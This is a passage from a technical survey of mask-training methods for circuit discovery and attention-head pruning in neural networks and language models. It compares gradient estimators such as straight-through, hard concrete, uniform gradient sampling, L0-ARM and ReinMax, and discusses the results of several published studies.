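A larger test used a nine-layer image classifier with random binary units. Several methods that optimise a smoothed version of the network, including the concrete relaxation, lowered the smoothed loss very effectively, but the loss of the binary network stalled or rose. This suggests checking the rounded mask's loss during a soft mask search, because the soft loss can keep falling after the binary circuit has stopped improving.

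In the same test, straight-through gradients worked well when the backward slope matched the noise distribution, but a popular version with a mismatched slope diverged in two of the three training conditions. Schoenbauer and colleagues found that the choice of slope makes little difference for weights rounded without noise. In the binary network, however, the gradient for an early unit passes through the substitute slopes of all the later units, so errors in the slope multiply. A fixed mask is more like the rounded weights because its gates don't depend on the model's activations, so no gate's gradient passes through another gate's step. A mismatched slope then only rescales each gate's gradient, which is harmless as long as it rescales the penalty by the same amount.

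### The relaxations side by side

All these estimators also have some variance from the choice of prompts in each batch, which the table leaves out.

| Relaxation | Source of bias | Source of variance | What the forward pass evaluates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through threshold | Uses the slope at 0 or 1 instead of the gap, with the other gates at one setting | No sampling noise, but gates near the threshold flip and disturb the others | One binary mask |
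| Gumbel, hard samples | Uses slopes at 0 and 1; high temperatures distort the size of the gradient | Random masks, plus a backward slope that gets noisier at low temperatures | A random binary mask |
| Gumbel, soft samples | Optimises a partly ablated model; the error grows with temperature | The same noise, which also gets worse at low temperatures | A random mask of fractional gates |
| Hard concrete | Optimises a partly ablated model; the penalty charges the full price for a barely open gate | Random gates; clipped samples give no loss gradient, so nearly closed gates rarely get one | A random mask of zeros, ones and fractions |
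| Continuous sparsification | Gives the exact gradient of a softened loss, which can be lowest at a fractional gate | No sampling noise | One fractional mask that becomes nearly binary as sharpness rises |

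## Uniform gradient sampling and other lower-error estimators

The exact gradient for a gate is the difference in loss between the gate being off and on, but backpropagation gives only the slope of the loss at one gate value between 0 (off) and 1 (on). Li and Janson proposed *uniform gradient sampling* (UGS), which estimates the difference by sampling slopes across the whole range. Other estimators reduce bias or variance, but few researchers have tried them on component masks.

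### One gate at a time

The average slope of the loss as one gate z goes from 0 to 1 equals that gate's marginal ablation gap. We can therefore estimate the gap by setting the gate to a number U drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, leaving every other gate at its sampled on/off setting, and backpropagating to get the slope at U. This estimate is noisy but unbiased, whatever the shape of the loss.

For the head whose partial ablation raises the loss by (1 − z)², the slope at z = U is −2(1 − U). A draw of U = 0.2 gives −1.6, a draw of 0.7 gives −0.6, and the average over all draws is −1, the correct value. The average is also −1 for the losses (1 − z)⁴ and 1 − z², for which other estimators led to wrong decisions. However, individual slopes are noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.58 for (1 − z)² and 1.13 for (1 − z)⁴.

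Estimating each gate this way would take a separate run for every component, or 32,491 runs per update for the edges of GPT-2 small.

### Many gates at once

UGS saves runs by making many gates fractional in the same run. For a gate with probability θ, let w = θ(1 − θ). In each run, the gate is

- a uniform random number between 0 and 1, with probability w;
- exactly 1, with probability θ − w/2;
- exactly 0 otherwise.

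A gate with θ = 0.9 is fractional in 9% of runs, fully on in 85.5% and fully off in 5.5%. The fractional draws reduce the probabilities of on and off by 4.5 percentage points each, because a uniform draw stands in for an even mix of the two in the other gates' estimates. The gate's average value is still θ.

The gradient for θ is then

λ + (average of ∂L/∂z over the runs in which this gate was fractional)

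and multiplying it by θ(1 − θ) gives the gradient for the gate parameter. Runs in which the gate was exactly 0 or 1 don't count towards its own average, but they provide a realistic background for the other gates.

Fractional gates bias each other's gradient estimates if the loss is curved. Suppose the loss is (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)² and the second head has θ = 0.5. The exact derivative for the first head is −0.5, because the second head is off half the time. If the second gate were always sampled uniformly between 0 and 1, the estimate would average −0.33. With the UGS rule, which makes the second gate fractional in a quarter of runs, the average is −0.46.

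Li and Janson chose the window w to balance this interference against noise. Making a gate fractional more often gives more slopes to average, so the variance of its own estimate falls in proportion to 1/w. The damage to the other gates' estimates grows roughly in proportion to w. Let V be the variance of a single slope and c the damage per unit of w. The total error is then approximately

V · [θ(1 − θ)]² / w + c · w

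The factor θ(1 − θ) appears because the goal is to reduce error in the gate parameter's gradient. The total error is lowest when w is proportional to θ(1 − θ) · √V. Li and Janson tried including √V, but it didn't improve the results. They suggest that gates with noisy slopes may also disturb other gates more, which would cancel the benefit of sampling them more often.

The window is widest for gates with θ near 0.5 and closes as θ approaches 0 or 1. Li and Janson start every gate parameter at 1 because random starting values led to worse circuits. This gives θ = 0.73, so about a fifth of the gates, or 6,400 edges in GPT-2 small, are initially fractional in each run, and the interference is not negligible at that stage. A hard concrete gate with the same parameter and the standard settings is fractional in 58% of samples.

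Batches generally contain 60 runs, with 12 masks for each of five prompts. Even so, a nearly closed gate can go a whole batch without a chance to reopen. With a gate parameter of −4, this happens in about a third of batches, because none of the gate's draws are fractional. If the penalty still acts in those steps, as in the published formula, a component needs a gap of about 1.5λ, rather than λ, to return. The figure was 3.3λ for a hard concrete gate with the same parameter value.

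### Results on GPT-2 small

Li and Janson compared UGS with three other searches over the edges of GPT-2 small: ACDC, the greedy search; edge attribution patching, which ranks all edges once by a gradient estimate of their importance; and hard concrete gates. They used two tasks, indirect object identification (choosing the right name) and Greater-Than (completing a year with a later one), and four kinds of ablation. UGS gave the lowest loss at any circuit size, on both tasks and with every kind of ablation.

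On the name task with counterfactual ablation, UGS found a circuit of 385 edges, 1.2% of the total, with a KL divergence of 0.220 from the full model. The circuit had 52% fewer edges than the smallest ACDC circuit with a comparable divergence, and its divergence was 48% lower than that of the best ACDC circuit of similar size.

Uniform gradient sampling's lead over hard concrete gates probably isn't due to a weak implementation of the gates. Li and Janson also ran Edge Pruning's own code, using the ablation settings from its original experiments, and it did no better than their implementation.

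On the name task, random circuits of 400 to 500 edges had an average divergence of 4.26, compared with 0.19 for a UGS circuit. The comparison with circuits found by hand depends more on the ablation method. With mean, resample (activations from another random prompt) or counterfactual ablation, UGS circuits for the name task were smaller than the hand-found one and had 84% to 85% less divergence. With the trained constants of optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size as the hand-found one was only 29% better. A large improvement in loss therefore doesn't necessarily mean that earlier researchers missed important components.

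After training, nearly all the UGS parameters were strongly positive or negative, so the final threshold hardly mattered. With hard concrete gates, many parameters were still near zero after 10,000 batches. Keeping or dropping those edges generally made little difference to performance, which is odd, because the penalty should have lowered the parameters of such edges. Perhaps these edges helped while many other gates were partly closed, but not in the final binary circuit.

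The edges UGS keeps still depend partly on random sampling. Chen and colleagues trace the randomness in Edge Pruning and DiscoGP to two sources, the noise drawn for every edge and the starting values of the gate parameters. UGS removes only the randomness that comes from the starting values.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, built on this method to turn small transformers into readable programs. The length of an exact translation grows exponentially with the number of layers, so they prune it in stages with trainable gates and replace the removed inputs with constants. They call a program faithful if it matches the model's answers on at least 90% of inputs. The method often produced faithful programs for models that could handle longer inputs than those in training, but not for models that couldn't. The study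 shows that the method is useful beyond its original tasks, but not that another estimator would have done worse.

### A different explanation for hard concrete gates

Louizos and colleagues attributed the success of hard concrete gates to their L0 penalty. Li and Janson think a more compelling explanation is that hard concrete sampling takes slopes at many points between 0 and 1, so it roughly approximates the average that UGS estimates.

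The accuracy of the approximation depends on the gate parameter. With the standard settings and log α = 0, the weighting is fairly even, and a slope at z = 0.5 counts about 1.8 times as much as one close to either end. At log α = −4, a slope just above 0 counts about 21 times as much as one just below 1. The estimate for a nearly closed gate therefore contains little information about what the component would do if it were fully on.

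The GPT-2 comparison supports part of this explanation. Li and Janson used the same penalty for both methods, so it can't explain why UGS did better. The penalty was based on the sum of the θ values, plus an extra term for edges whose components have few other edges. But they didn't vary it, so the experiments don't show that its L0 form is unimportant. UGS also makes fewer gates fractional, which could explain its lead just as well as the even weighting of slopes.

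Two experiments would separate these possibilities:

1. Keep the hard concrete samples in the forward pass, but reweight their slopes so that every value between 0 and 1 counts equally. If the explanation is right, this should recover much of the lead of UGS.
2. Train hard concrete gates once with the exact probability of being open as the penalty and once with the sum of the θ values, then compare circuits of equal size. Similar circuits would suggest that the L0 form matters little.

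A penalty per component would still be necessary, because without one the objective does not favor closing a gate that does no harm. It would also help to measure the exact marginal ablation gap for a small set of edges, by switching each one on and off, and compare both estimates with it.

### Scores on the MIB benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) independently tested UGS in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. Their main score for circuits measures how much a circuit's preference between two answers differs from the full model's, across circuit sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, where 0 is perfect. They also trained a model to contain a known circuit and measured how well each method identified its edges, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

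| Method | GPT-2 small, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| UGS | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

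UGS did well on the names task but clearly worse than the attribution methods on multiple-choice questions. The multiple-choice dataset has only 260 examples, which may be too few for training a mask. The score may also suit UGS poorly because it depends on ranking edges well at every circuit size, while UGS searches for a good circuit at one penalty and pushes nearly all its gates toward 0 or 1.

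The strongest competing methods also average gradients. Integrated gradients evaluates the gradient at several points, five in this benchmark, between the altered prompt and the original. Unlike UGS, it doesn't recompute the scores as other edges are removed. Integrated gradients uses much less memory, and Mueller and colleagues could not run UGS on the larger models, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. UGS was the only learned mask among their circuit methods, so the benchmark doesn't compare it with hard concrete or thresholded gates.

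### L0-ARM: unbiased gradients from two runs

Li and Ji (2019), in *L0-ARM*, avoid slopes altogether. They draw a uniform number u for each gate and run the network with two binary masks. In the first, a gate is on if u is below θ. In the second, it is on if u is above 1 − θ. The gradient estimate for each gate parameter is

(loss with second mask − loss with first mask) · (u − ½)

This estimator is unbiased for a loss of any shape and never needs a fractional gate, but it requires one extra forward pass. A variant called L0-AR needs less compute because it uses only the first mask. It is also unbiased, but noisier.

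The two-mask estimate still contains the noise from all the other gates. In the earlier example with 100 gates at θ = 0.5, where each closed gate adds 1 to the loss, the exact gradient for a gate parameter is −0.25. The standard deviation of the two-mask estimate is about 2.9, or 11.5 times the gradient. REINFORCE with the mean loss subtracted has a ratio of 10 and requires only one run per estimate. The second mask replaces the subtracted mean but doesn't reduce the noise from the other gates, which is the main problem when a circuit search has tens of thousands of edges.

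Li and Ji tested L0-ARM on neurons and convolution filters, training the weights along with the gates. In a small digit-recognition network, with the same penalty for both methods, L0-ARM removed 95.5% of the weights and hard concrete gates removed 91.1%. Both pruned networks were 99.1% accurate. In the gated layers of a wide residual network, L0-ARM removed about half the weights and hard concrete gates removed none.

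The learning rate can explain much of the second result, which makes it weaker evidence for unbiased gradients than it looks. Li and Ji made their gates seven times steeper than the usual sigmoid. With gradient descent, this makes each change in the logit 49 times larger, because each step in the underlying parameter is seven times larger and each unit of that step moves the logit seven times further. Gallego-Posada and colleagues later got hard concrete gates to prune the same type of network by raising the gates' learning rate 60-fold.

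The amount pruned is also suspiciously constant. On two datasets, with two penalty weights and both versions of the estimator, it was always between 49.4% and 50.9%, and each layer lost roughly half its filters. Li and Ji point out that they started with 70% of the filters on, so the starting values alone don't explain this. But doubling the penalty should have changed the result if importance decided which filters stayed. Noise may have determined many of the choices, with the remaining weights then adapting to the filters that were left, which the weights of a frozen model can't do.

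### Gaussian gates

*Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates* keeps the clipping of hard concrete gates but uses Gaussian noise. Each gate is a trainable number μ plus noise with a fixed standard deviation σ, clipped to the range from 0 to 1. It is open with probability Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so the expected L0 penalty can again be computed exactly. The method needs no extra runs.

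The argument for Gaussian noise is that the logistic noise in hard concrete gates has heavier tails, and the resulting variance makes the selected set unstable. This instability does little harm in compression, where any sufficiently small network will do, but circuit search needs a stable selection, so the argument applies there too.

In the main test of stability, networks learned to tell handwritten 3s from 8s using about six pixels. Over 20 runs, the variance in the number of selected pixels was 3.8 with hard concrete gates and 1 with Gaussian gates, which also selected pixels more consistently. Accuracy was about the same (91.7% and 92.4%).

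The study also compares its gates with a noise-free version that uses the same kind of penalty, a comparison that the circuit studies lack. In a linear regression with 10 relevant inputs among 64, the noisy gates needed fewer data points to find all 10. In one run without noise, the gate for a relevant input closed and never reopened because its gradient had vanished, whereas with noise such a gate reopened after about 4,000 epochs.

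Lighter tails also make a closed gate less likely to reopen. With σ = 0.5, a gate opens in 2.3% of samples at μ = −1 but in only 0.003% at μ = −2. All these tests select input variables, and a linear regression lacks the later layers that make partial ablation a problem in transformers.

### Less noise from the same hard gates

The *Rao-Blackwellised* Gumbel estimator, which Paulus and colleagues used in their parsing experiment, averages the backward slope over noise draws that give the same hard gate. For the earlier gate with log α = 1 and a temperature of 0.1, this averaging lowers the slope's standard deviation from about 0.54 to about 0.09.

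The model still runs only once per mask. *Beyond ReinMax* reports that the estimator was about three times slower in its experiments, but those used small networks. In a large language model, running the model takes most of the time, so the extra draws should add little. For a binary gate at a temperature of 1, an exact formula makes them unnecessary.

The bias and the noise from the other gates remain. Paulus and colleagues found that the method helped most with small batches and low temperatures.

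### Using the slopes at both ends

ReinMax, an estimator from 2023, reduces the bias of straight-through gradients. *Beyond ReinMax* explains ReinMax as an estimate of the area under the slope curve between 0 and 1. The straight-through estimator uses the slope at the sampled end for the whole interval, as in the rectangle rule. ReinMax averages the slopes at both ends, as in the trapezoidal rule. UGS estimates the same area by sampling points inside the interval.

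Each run gives the slope of the loss at only one end, z = 0 or z = 1. For a binary gate, ReinMax therefore multiplies the slope by (1 − θ)/2 if the gate is on and by θ/2 if it is off. This gives both ends equal weight on average, however rarely one of them occurs. For the loss (1 − z)², the result is the exact gap in loss between on and off at every θ. For (1 − z)⁴, it gives a gap of 2 instead of 1, so a search would still keep components it should remove.

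The equal weighting adds variance because a few rare samples supply half of the estimate. In a small generative model, ReinMax gradients had a standard deviation of 7.4, compared with 2.7 for straight-through gradients. *Beyond ReinMax* proposes two corrections. ReinMax-Rao replaces the noisiest term with a Rao-Blackwellised one, which gives lower variance but more bias than either ReinMax or ReinMax-CV. ReinMax-CV subtracts a correlated quantity and adds back an estimate of its average, and its variance and bias fall between those of the other two.

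At least one of the new versions beat ReinMax in five of six training comparisons, but the differences were small. In one comparison, the training loss was 97.6 for ReinMax-Rao, 98.0 for ReinMax and 113.3 for the basic straight-through estimator. ReinMax-Rao did best when each variable had 16 or 64 options. Masks may benefit less because a gate has only two options.

*Beyond ReinMax* considers adding the slope at the midpoint, as in Simpson's rule, but argues against this because the loss should receive only valid discrete choices. That objection matters less in circuit search, where one can always compute a partial ablation, and UGS depends on doing so.

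The studies that introduced the Rao-Blackwellised and ReinMax-type estimators tested them on tasks such as generative modelling and parsing, not on component masks. Recent circuit searches have mostly used plain straight-through gradients, as Gao and colleagues did, or ordinary Gumbel samples, as in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*. The Rao-Blackwellised estimator would be the easiest to add to a search that uses hard Gumbel samples, because it leaves the forward pass and the penalty unchanged.

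## Pruning attention heads: the relaxations compared

Attention heads are a convenient test for mask training because most models have between a few dozen and about a thousand of them, and researchers have pruned them with several of the relaxations described so far. They have done this in frozen models and in models that keep training, so we can see how much of a method's success comes from retraining.

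### Two approaches from 2019

Michel and colleagues, having found that removing a single head rarely matters, went on to remove many at once. They scored each head by the average over examples of

|∂L/∂z|

where L is the loss and z is the head's gate. They normalised the scores within each layer, then removed the lowest-scoring heads, 10% of the total at a time, without retraining. A large English–French translation model could lose about 20% of its heads, and BERT about 40%, before quality noticeably dropped. Removing more caused a sharp fall.

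This ranking worked better than one based on the measured effect of removing each head, possibly because most of those effects were too small to distinguish from noise. The absolute value was crucial because a head's positive and negative effects on different examples would otherwise cancel. But it discards the direction of the effect, so a head that makes every prediction worse scores as high as one that makes every prediction better.

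Voita and colleagues trained the gates instead. They wanted to switch unimportant heads off rather than just weaken them, so they used an L0 penalty and hard concrete gates, which can equal exactly 0.

Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder of their English–Russian translation model while pruning its heads, and the model did almost as well with 10 of its 48 encoder heads. A version trained on film subtitles lost only 0.25 BLEU with 4 encoder heads. Nearly all the gates ended up almost always open or almost always closed. Voita and colleagues attributed this to the noise, but reported no results for a version without it.

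Before pruning, some heads had one of three kinds of specialised role: attending to an adjacent word, following a grammatical relation such as verb to subject, or attending to the rarest words in the sentence. These specialised heads were pruned last, and a model with 17 heads still had every role. As more heads were removed, heads that had attended to adjacent words began to follow grammatical relations too, so the surviving heads don't necessarily do what they did in the original model.

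Another experiment gated the decoder's heads as well and kept 58 of 144 heads. The pruned model scored 0.24 BLEU below the full model, while a model trained from scratch with the same arrangement of heads scored 0.65 below it, so starting from the full model helped.

### Five methods on the same models

*Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2021) compares its own method with the 2019 methods on two models. The first is BERT, which has 144 heads and was tested on judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The second is a German–English translation model with 72 heads.

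Their own method uses the Gumbel top-K recursion to select exactly K heads with soft gates. They ran it in two ways. In *pipelined* pruning, they trained the model first, froze its weights and then learned the gates for one more epoch. In *joint* pruning, the gates and weights trained together. They compared these with three other methods:

- the gradient ranking of Michel and colleagues, applied to the trained model, with scores recomputed as heads disappear;
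- the hard concrete gates of Voita and colleagues, trained jointly with the weights;
- a hard top-K selection with straight-through gradients, also trained jointly.

The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent and the translation model's BLEU score.

| Task | Heads kept | Gradient ranking, frozen | Gumbel top-K, frozen | Hard concrete, joint | Straight-through top-K, joint | Gumbel top-K, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
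| BERT | 72 | 82.5 | 83.0 | 83.9 | 84.1 | 83.5 |
| | 24 | 47.5 | 70.7 | 81.0 | 81.4 | 81.5 |
| | 12 | 40.6 | 56.3 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 79.7 |
| | 8 | 36.2 | 45.7 | 74.1 | 69.3 | 77.6 |
| | 4 | 33.5 | 42.6 | 73.1 | 65.4 | 75.1 |
| | 2 | 32.7 | 38.3 | 62.9 | 57.1 | 72.1 |
| Translation | 48 | 2.6 | 31.6 | 34.2 | 34.0 | 34.8 |
| | 24 | 0.1 | 20.4 | 33.4 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| | 12 | 0.1 | 3.8 | 32.3 | 30.7 | 32.7 |
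| | 4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 29.1 | 25.5 | 30.3 |

The three joint methods perform nearly equally until fewer than a sixth of the heads remain (24 in BERT, 12 in the translation model). Below that, joint Gumbel top-K is usually ahead. With 4 heads left, the translation model it pruned scored 4.22 BLEU lower than the unpruned one. At 80% accuracy, the BERT model it pruned ran about 33% faster and was about 24% smaller.

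The methods mostly removed the same kinds of head. In the translation model, Gumbel top-K kept mostly the heads through which the decoder attends to the source sentence, and removed every encoder self-attention head once fewer than 16 heads were left. Michel et al. and Voita et al. had also found that the heads linking the decoder to the encoder were the hardest to remove.

### Which differences come from the estimator

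Joint training accounts for the largest differences. With the same Gumbel top-K relaxation and 12 heads, BERT scored 56.3% when its weights were frozen and 79.7% when they were trained along with the gates. The three joint methods differ by only 6 points at that size. Some of the 23-point gap may reflect training time, since the gates trained for one epoch in the frozen model and three in joint training (60 in the translation model).

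On the frozen models, learned gates did much better than gradient ranking when few heads remained. But on BERT, gradient ranking did better at seven of the eight sizes from 48 to 132 heads. It takes little compute and is adequate for light pruning of that model.

The ranking's very poor result in translation is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues used it to remove 28 of a model's 72 heads, and the pruned model scored 2.3 BLEU. Michel and colleagues had removed up to 40% of the heads from a model trained on the same German–English dataset and kept 85% to 90% of its BLEU score. The two models had different numbers of heads, but such a large discrepancy suggests that implementation details also mattered.

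Comparing straight-through with Gumbel top-K best isolates the effect of the relaxation, because both methods fix K and train jointly. On BERT, Gumbel top-K scored 6 to 15 points higher with 2 to 8 heads, and the two tied with one head. This fits the Gumbel results on generative models and on Qwen2.5, where soft samples also trained better than hard ones. The test doesn't show whether the soft gates or their falling temperature made the difference. Individual scores are noisy; for example, straight-through BERT reached 78.9% with 11 heads but 73.8% with 12.

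Hard concrete gates and Gumbel top-K use different estimators and also control the number of heads differently. With hard concrete gates, the number kept depends on a penalty weight λ. Raising λ from 0.0009 to 0.0014 cut the number of heads from 30 to 11, but a higher λ sometimes left more heads. No λ, however small, kept more than 117 of the 144 heads.

Li and colleagues compared models with equal numbers of heads by putting back the discarded heads with the highest gate values or removing the kept heads with the lowest. This adjustment probably hurt the hard concrete scores, because the weights had adapted to a different set of heads. Gumbel top-K led on BERT at every size from 2 to 12 heads, usually by 2 or 3 points, but some of that lead could come from the adjustment rather than the estimator.

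Fixing K doesn't explain the lead by itself either. Straight-through top-K also fixes the number of heads kept, but on BERT it did worse than hard concrete gates at seven of the eight head counts from 1 to 8.

### Why the temperature has to fall

For BERT, Li and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1,000 to 10⁻⁸ over 25,000 steps. At the starting temperature, the differences between heads hardly affect the soft selection. With K = 12, every gate therefore starts close to 12/144, which scales all 144 heads to about a twelfth of their normal strength.

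The choice of heads stopped changing after 14,000 steps, when the temperature was about 0.0007. Accuracy then kept improving as the weights adapted to the 12 chosen heads. Without the falling temperature, the selection never settled. With K = 108, some heads swapped in and out throughout training, although 91.7% of the heads stayed the same after 17,000 steps.

A lower temperature probably stops the swapping indirectly, through the network's weights, because it doesn't affect which K noisy scores are highest. As the gates approach 0 or 1, the network adapts to the heads that are on, which makes them more useful and raises their scores further. If so, the final selection depends partly on early chance, and a frozen model would lack this feedback.

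The translation model started at a temperature of 0.1, one ten-thousandth of BERT's, so its gates were much closer to binary from the beginning. The best schedule depends on the model and task.

### Pruning heads in frozen language models

Many heads can be removed from a frozen model if the gates are trained on the right objective. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro, 2026) uses thresholded gates with straight-through gradients on GPT-2-XL, which has 1,200 heads. The loss adds a penalty for each open head to any increase in prediction loss over the original model. All gates start open and train for 1,000 steps. The final mask is the one with the best result on its batch, which may not be the last mask.

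The search removed 729 heads, and perplexity on Wikipedia text improved from 10.08 to 9.16. Removing the same number at random raised it to 146.82. The pruned model also reproduced far fewer training passages word for word, which was the purpose of the study.

A lower perplexity than the original model's means that the mask tuned the model to Wikipedia as well as removing redundant heads. When Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro trained the gates on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, the search chose a different set of heads to remove, 558 in all. They evaluated each pruned model's language skills only on the benchmark used to select its heads, so the removed heads may still matter for other text.

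Gumbel gates are also still in use. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) looked for heads in Llama-3.1-8B that cause a particular error. After the sentence "The capital of Japan is Tokyo", the model becomes more likely to give Tokyo as the capital of China. They trained hard Gumbel gates with straight-through gradients to find heads whose removal reduces this effect, then removed the top 80 by trained score.

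A second list contained the heads that turned up most often in separate searches on different kinds of fact. Removing the top 20 heads on this list restored 36% of the lost preference for the right answer, against 21% for the top 20 from a single search over all the kinds. With 80 heads removed, the single search did slightly better. Its scores therefore identified a good group of 80 heads but were less reliable for ranking the heads within that group.

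*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* also applies the fixed-K approach, but to frozen models. It selects exactly 32 heads in each of three models, about 3% to 4% of each model's heads. That number was chosen on validation data, where the learned sets changed the models' answers more than random sets of the same size did.

### Causal head gating

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, use trained gates to classify heads instead of pruning them. Each head in a frozen Llama 3 model gets a plain sigmoid gate G = σ(g), which multiplies its output. There is no noise, no rising sharpness and no hard step. Training minimises

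prediction loss − λ · (sum of the gate parameters g, each clipped to a fixed range)

and runs three times:

1. With λ = 0, the gates move only to improve predictions.
2. Starting from that result, a positive λ pushes every gate open. The final gates are called G⁺.
3. Starting from the same result, a negative λ pushes every gate closed, which gives G⁻.

The two extra runs are necessary because a head that doesn't affect the task gets no gradient from the prediction loss, so its gate stays where it is. A high value in the first run might therefore mean that the head is useful or only that nothing moved its gate. Pushing the gates in both directions separates three cases.

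| Role | G⁺ (pressure to keep) | G⁻ (pressure to remove) | Expected effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | high | high | predictions get worse |
| Interfering | low | low | predictions improve |
| Irrelevant | high | low | little change |

The size of λ sets how useful a head must be to stay open. Suppose the loss falls linearly by a total of s as a head's gate G opens from 0 to 1. The loss then pushes the gate parameter up with force s · G(1 − G), which is at most s/4. If the pressure to remove the head has strength |λ|, any head with s below 4|λ| closes. A head with s = 10|λ| settles at G ≈ 0.89 if it starts above 0.11.

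Nam and colleagues applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using 10 random seeds for each combination of model and task. At a cut-off score of 0.5, 25.6% of heads were facilitating on grammar tasks and 27.4% on common-sense questions. More than 60% were irrelevant on both. On mathematics, 52.6% were facilitating.

To check the labels, they switched individual heads fully on or off and measured the probability of the correct text. This probability fell without the facilitating heads, rose without the interfering ones and barely changed without the irrelevant ones. But the other heads kept their fractional gates from G⁺, so the test doesn't show what each head does in the intact model.

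The labels varied greatly between seeds. In the 1-billion-parameter model, 72.1% of heads were labelled facilitating for grammar in at least one run, but only 1.2% were in all ten. For mathematics, the figures were 81.1% and 38.3%. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain many overlapping sets of heads that can each do the task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active.

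Redundancy would produce this pattern. If two heads are interchangeable, pressure to keep heads leaves both on, but pressure to remove them can leave only one. The remaining head then counts as facilitating and the other as irrelevant, and a different seed can swap these labels. If each outcome is equally likely, a given head would have about a one in a thousand chance of surviving all ten runs. Some of the variation could still come from the optimiser, and the number of seeds alone can't separate the two causes.

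A variant of the method trains a single mask to keep one ability and destroy another. Such a mask could disable learning from examples in the prompt while leaving the ability to follow written instructions, or the reverse, and the effect carried over to a task left out of training. On forming plurals, the mask meant to disable instruction following lowered accuracy with instructions from 98% to 0%, and accuracy with examples from 98% to 92%. The mask meant to disable learning from examples separated the two abilities less well, because it lowered accuracy with instructions, which it was supposed to preserve, from 98% to 21%.

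### Adding feed-forward blocks

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) extended causal head gating to feed-forward (MLP) blocks to study why language models answer unanswerable questions instead of saying that they have no answer. They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

The *commit–abstain margin* is the model's highest score for a word that would begin an answer minus its highest score for a word that would begin a refusal, such as "Unfortunately", measured before the model writes anything. The gates are trained to raise this margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. As before, a run without pressure is followed by two more, one with pressure to keep heads and one with pressure to remove them.

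Training every gate together would take too much computation, so Nguyen and colleagues first ranked the components by how much their contribution to the margin differs between the two kinds of question. They gave gates only to the top 72 to 87 components in each model (81 of about 700 in Llama 3B) and left the rest fully on.

The final circuits contained a median of 5.2% of a model's components (range 2.0% to 11.8%), and on average a quarter of those components were feed-forward blocks. About 80% of gate values ended below 0.1 or above 0.9. Halving or doubling λ in three of the models gave circuits with a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.83 to the originals.

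These circuits look much more stable than the head roles found by Nam and colleagues, but part of the stability comes from the procedure. A component enters the circuit only if it gets the same role in at least 8 of 10 runs, which excludes interchangeable components whose roles change from run to run. The initial ranking had also removed most of the alternatives.

Nguyen and colleagues call a component *commitment-promoting* if its gate stays open under pressure to remove it, and *abstention-promoting* if its gate stays closed under pressure to keep it. These names can mislead, because they depend on whether the component helps with the training objective, which may not match its effect on the model's tendency to answer. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a component that adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. It pushes the model towards answering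 in both cases, but the method labels it abstention-promoting because closing its gate helps to separate the two kinds of question.

Full ablation supported the commitment-promoting label more clearly than the abstention-promoting one. The test measured how well the margin separates the two kinds of question, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing the commitment-promoting components lowered this score by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 for random sets of the same size. Removing the abstention-promoting components lowered it by 0.03, although training had closed their gates to improve its objective, the average difference in margin. A closed gate doesn't guarantee that removing the component will improve separation, because the training objective differs from the separation score and the other gates had different values during training.

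### What soft gates can and cannot show

Soft gates suit these studies because the studies aim to describe what many components do, not to produce a smaller network. Nam and colleagues wanted graded scores and a method that works on any text without specially designed prompts. A sigmoid gate adds only one parameter per head, and fitting the gates takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters. The studies don't compare soft gates with hard ones.

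A gate that stays open despite removal pressure is good evidence that closing it slightly would raise the task loss, but weaker evidence about the effect of removing the head completely. Consider two heads whose removal would each raise the loss by 1, under a removal pressure of 0.15. If the loss rises at a constant rate as the gate closes, the gate settles at 0.82 and the head counts as facilitating. With the earlier loss (1 − z)⁴, the gate settles at 0.47, so a cut-off of 0.5 classifies the head as irrelevant.

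Soft gates can also improve predictions by turning a head down to 70% of its strength. This suggests that its normal strength isn't ideal for the task, but doesn't show that the head is harmful. When most gates end near 0 or 1, as in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, these problems affect fewer components.

The remedy is to test the chosen heads with hard gates in an otherwise intact model. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) do this in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* to reduce overconfident mistakes on multiple-choice questions. They fit soft gates separately to confident correct and confident wrong answers, use a threshold of 0.5 on the gates to assign roles to the heads, and switch off six to eight heads completely. On five benchmarks, the models' confidence then matched their accuracy better, and accuracy stayed about the same.

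This result supports the intervention more than it supports the labels. Nam and colleagues call a head irrelevant if its gate closes under pressure to remove it and opens under pressure to keep it. Ren and colleagues call a head with the same pattern interfering. They then rank candidates by the higher of the two gate values, so a head whose gate follows the pressure can rank as high as one whose gate stays open in both runs.

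## From trained gates to the components that are kept

After training, some rule has to turn the gate parameters into a list of components. If nearly every gate ends at 0 or 1, any sensible rule gives the same list. But hard concrete training can leave many gate parameters near zero, as Li and Janson found on GPT-2 small, and then the choice of rule determines much of the circuit.

### Three cut-offs for hard concrete gates

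With the usual settings (a temperature of 2/3 and a stretch from −0.1 to 1.1), at least three rules are defensible:

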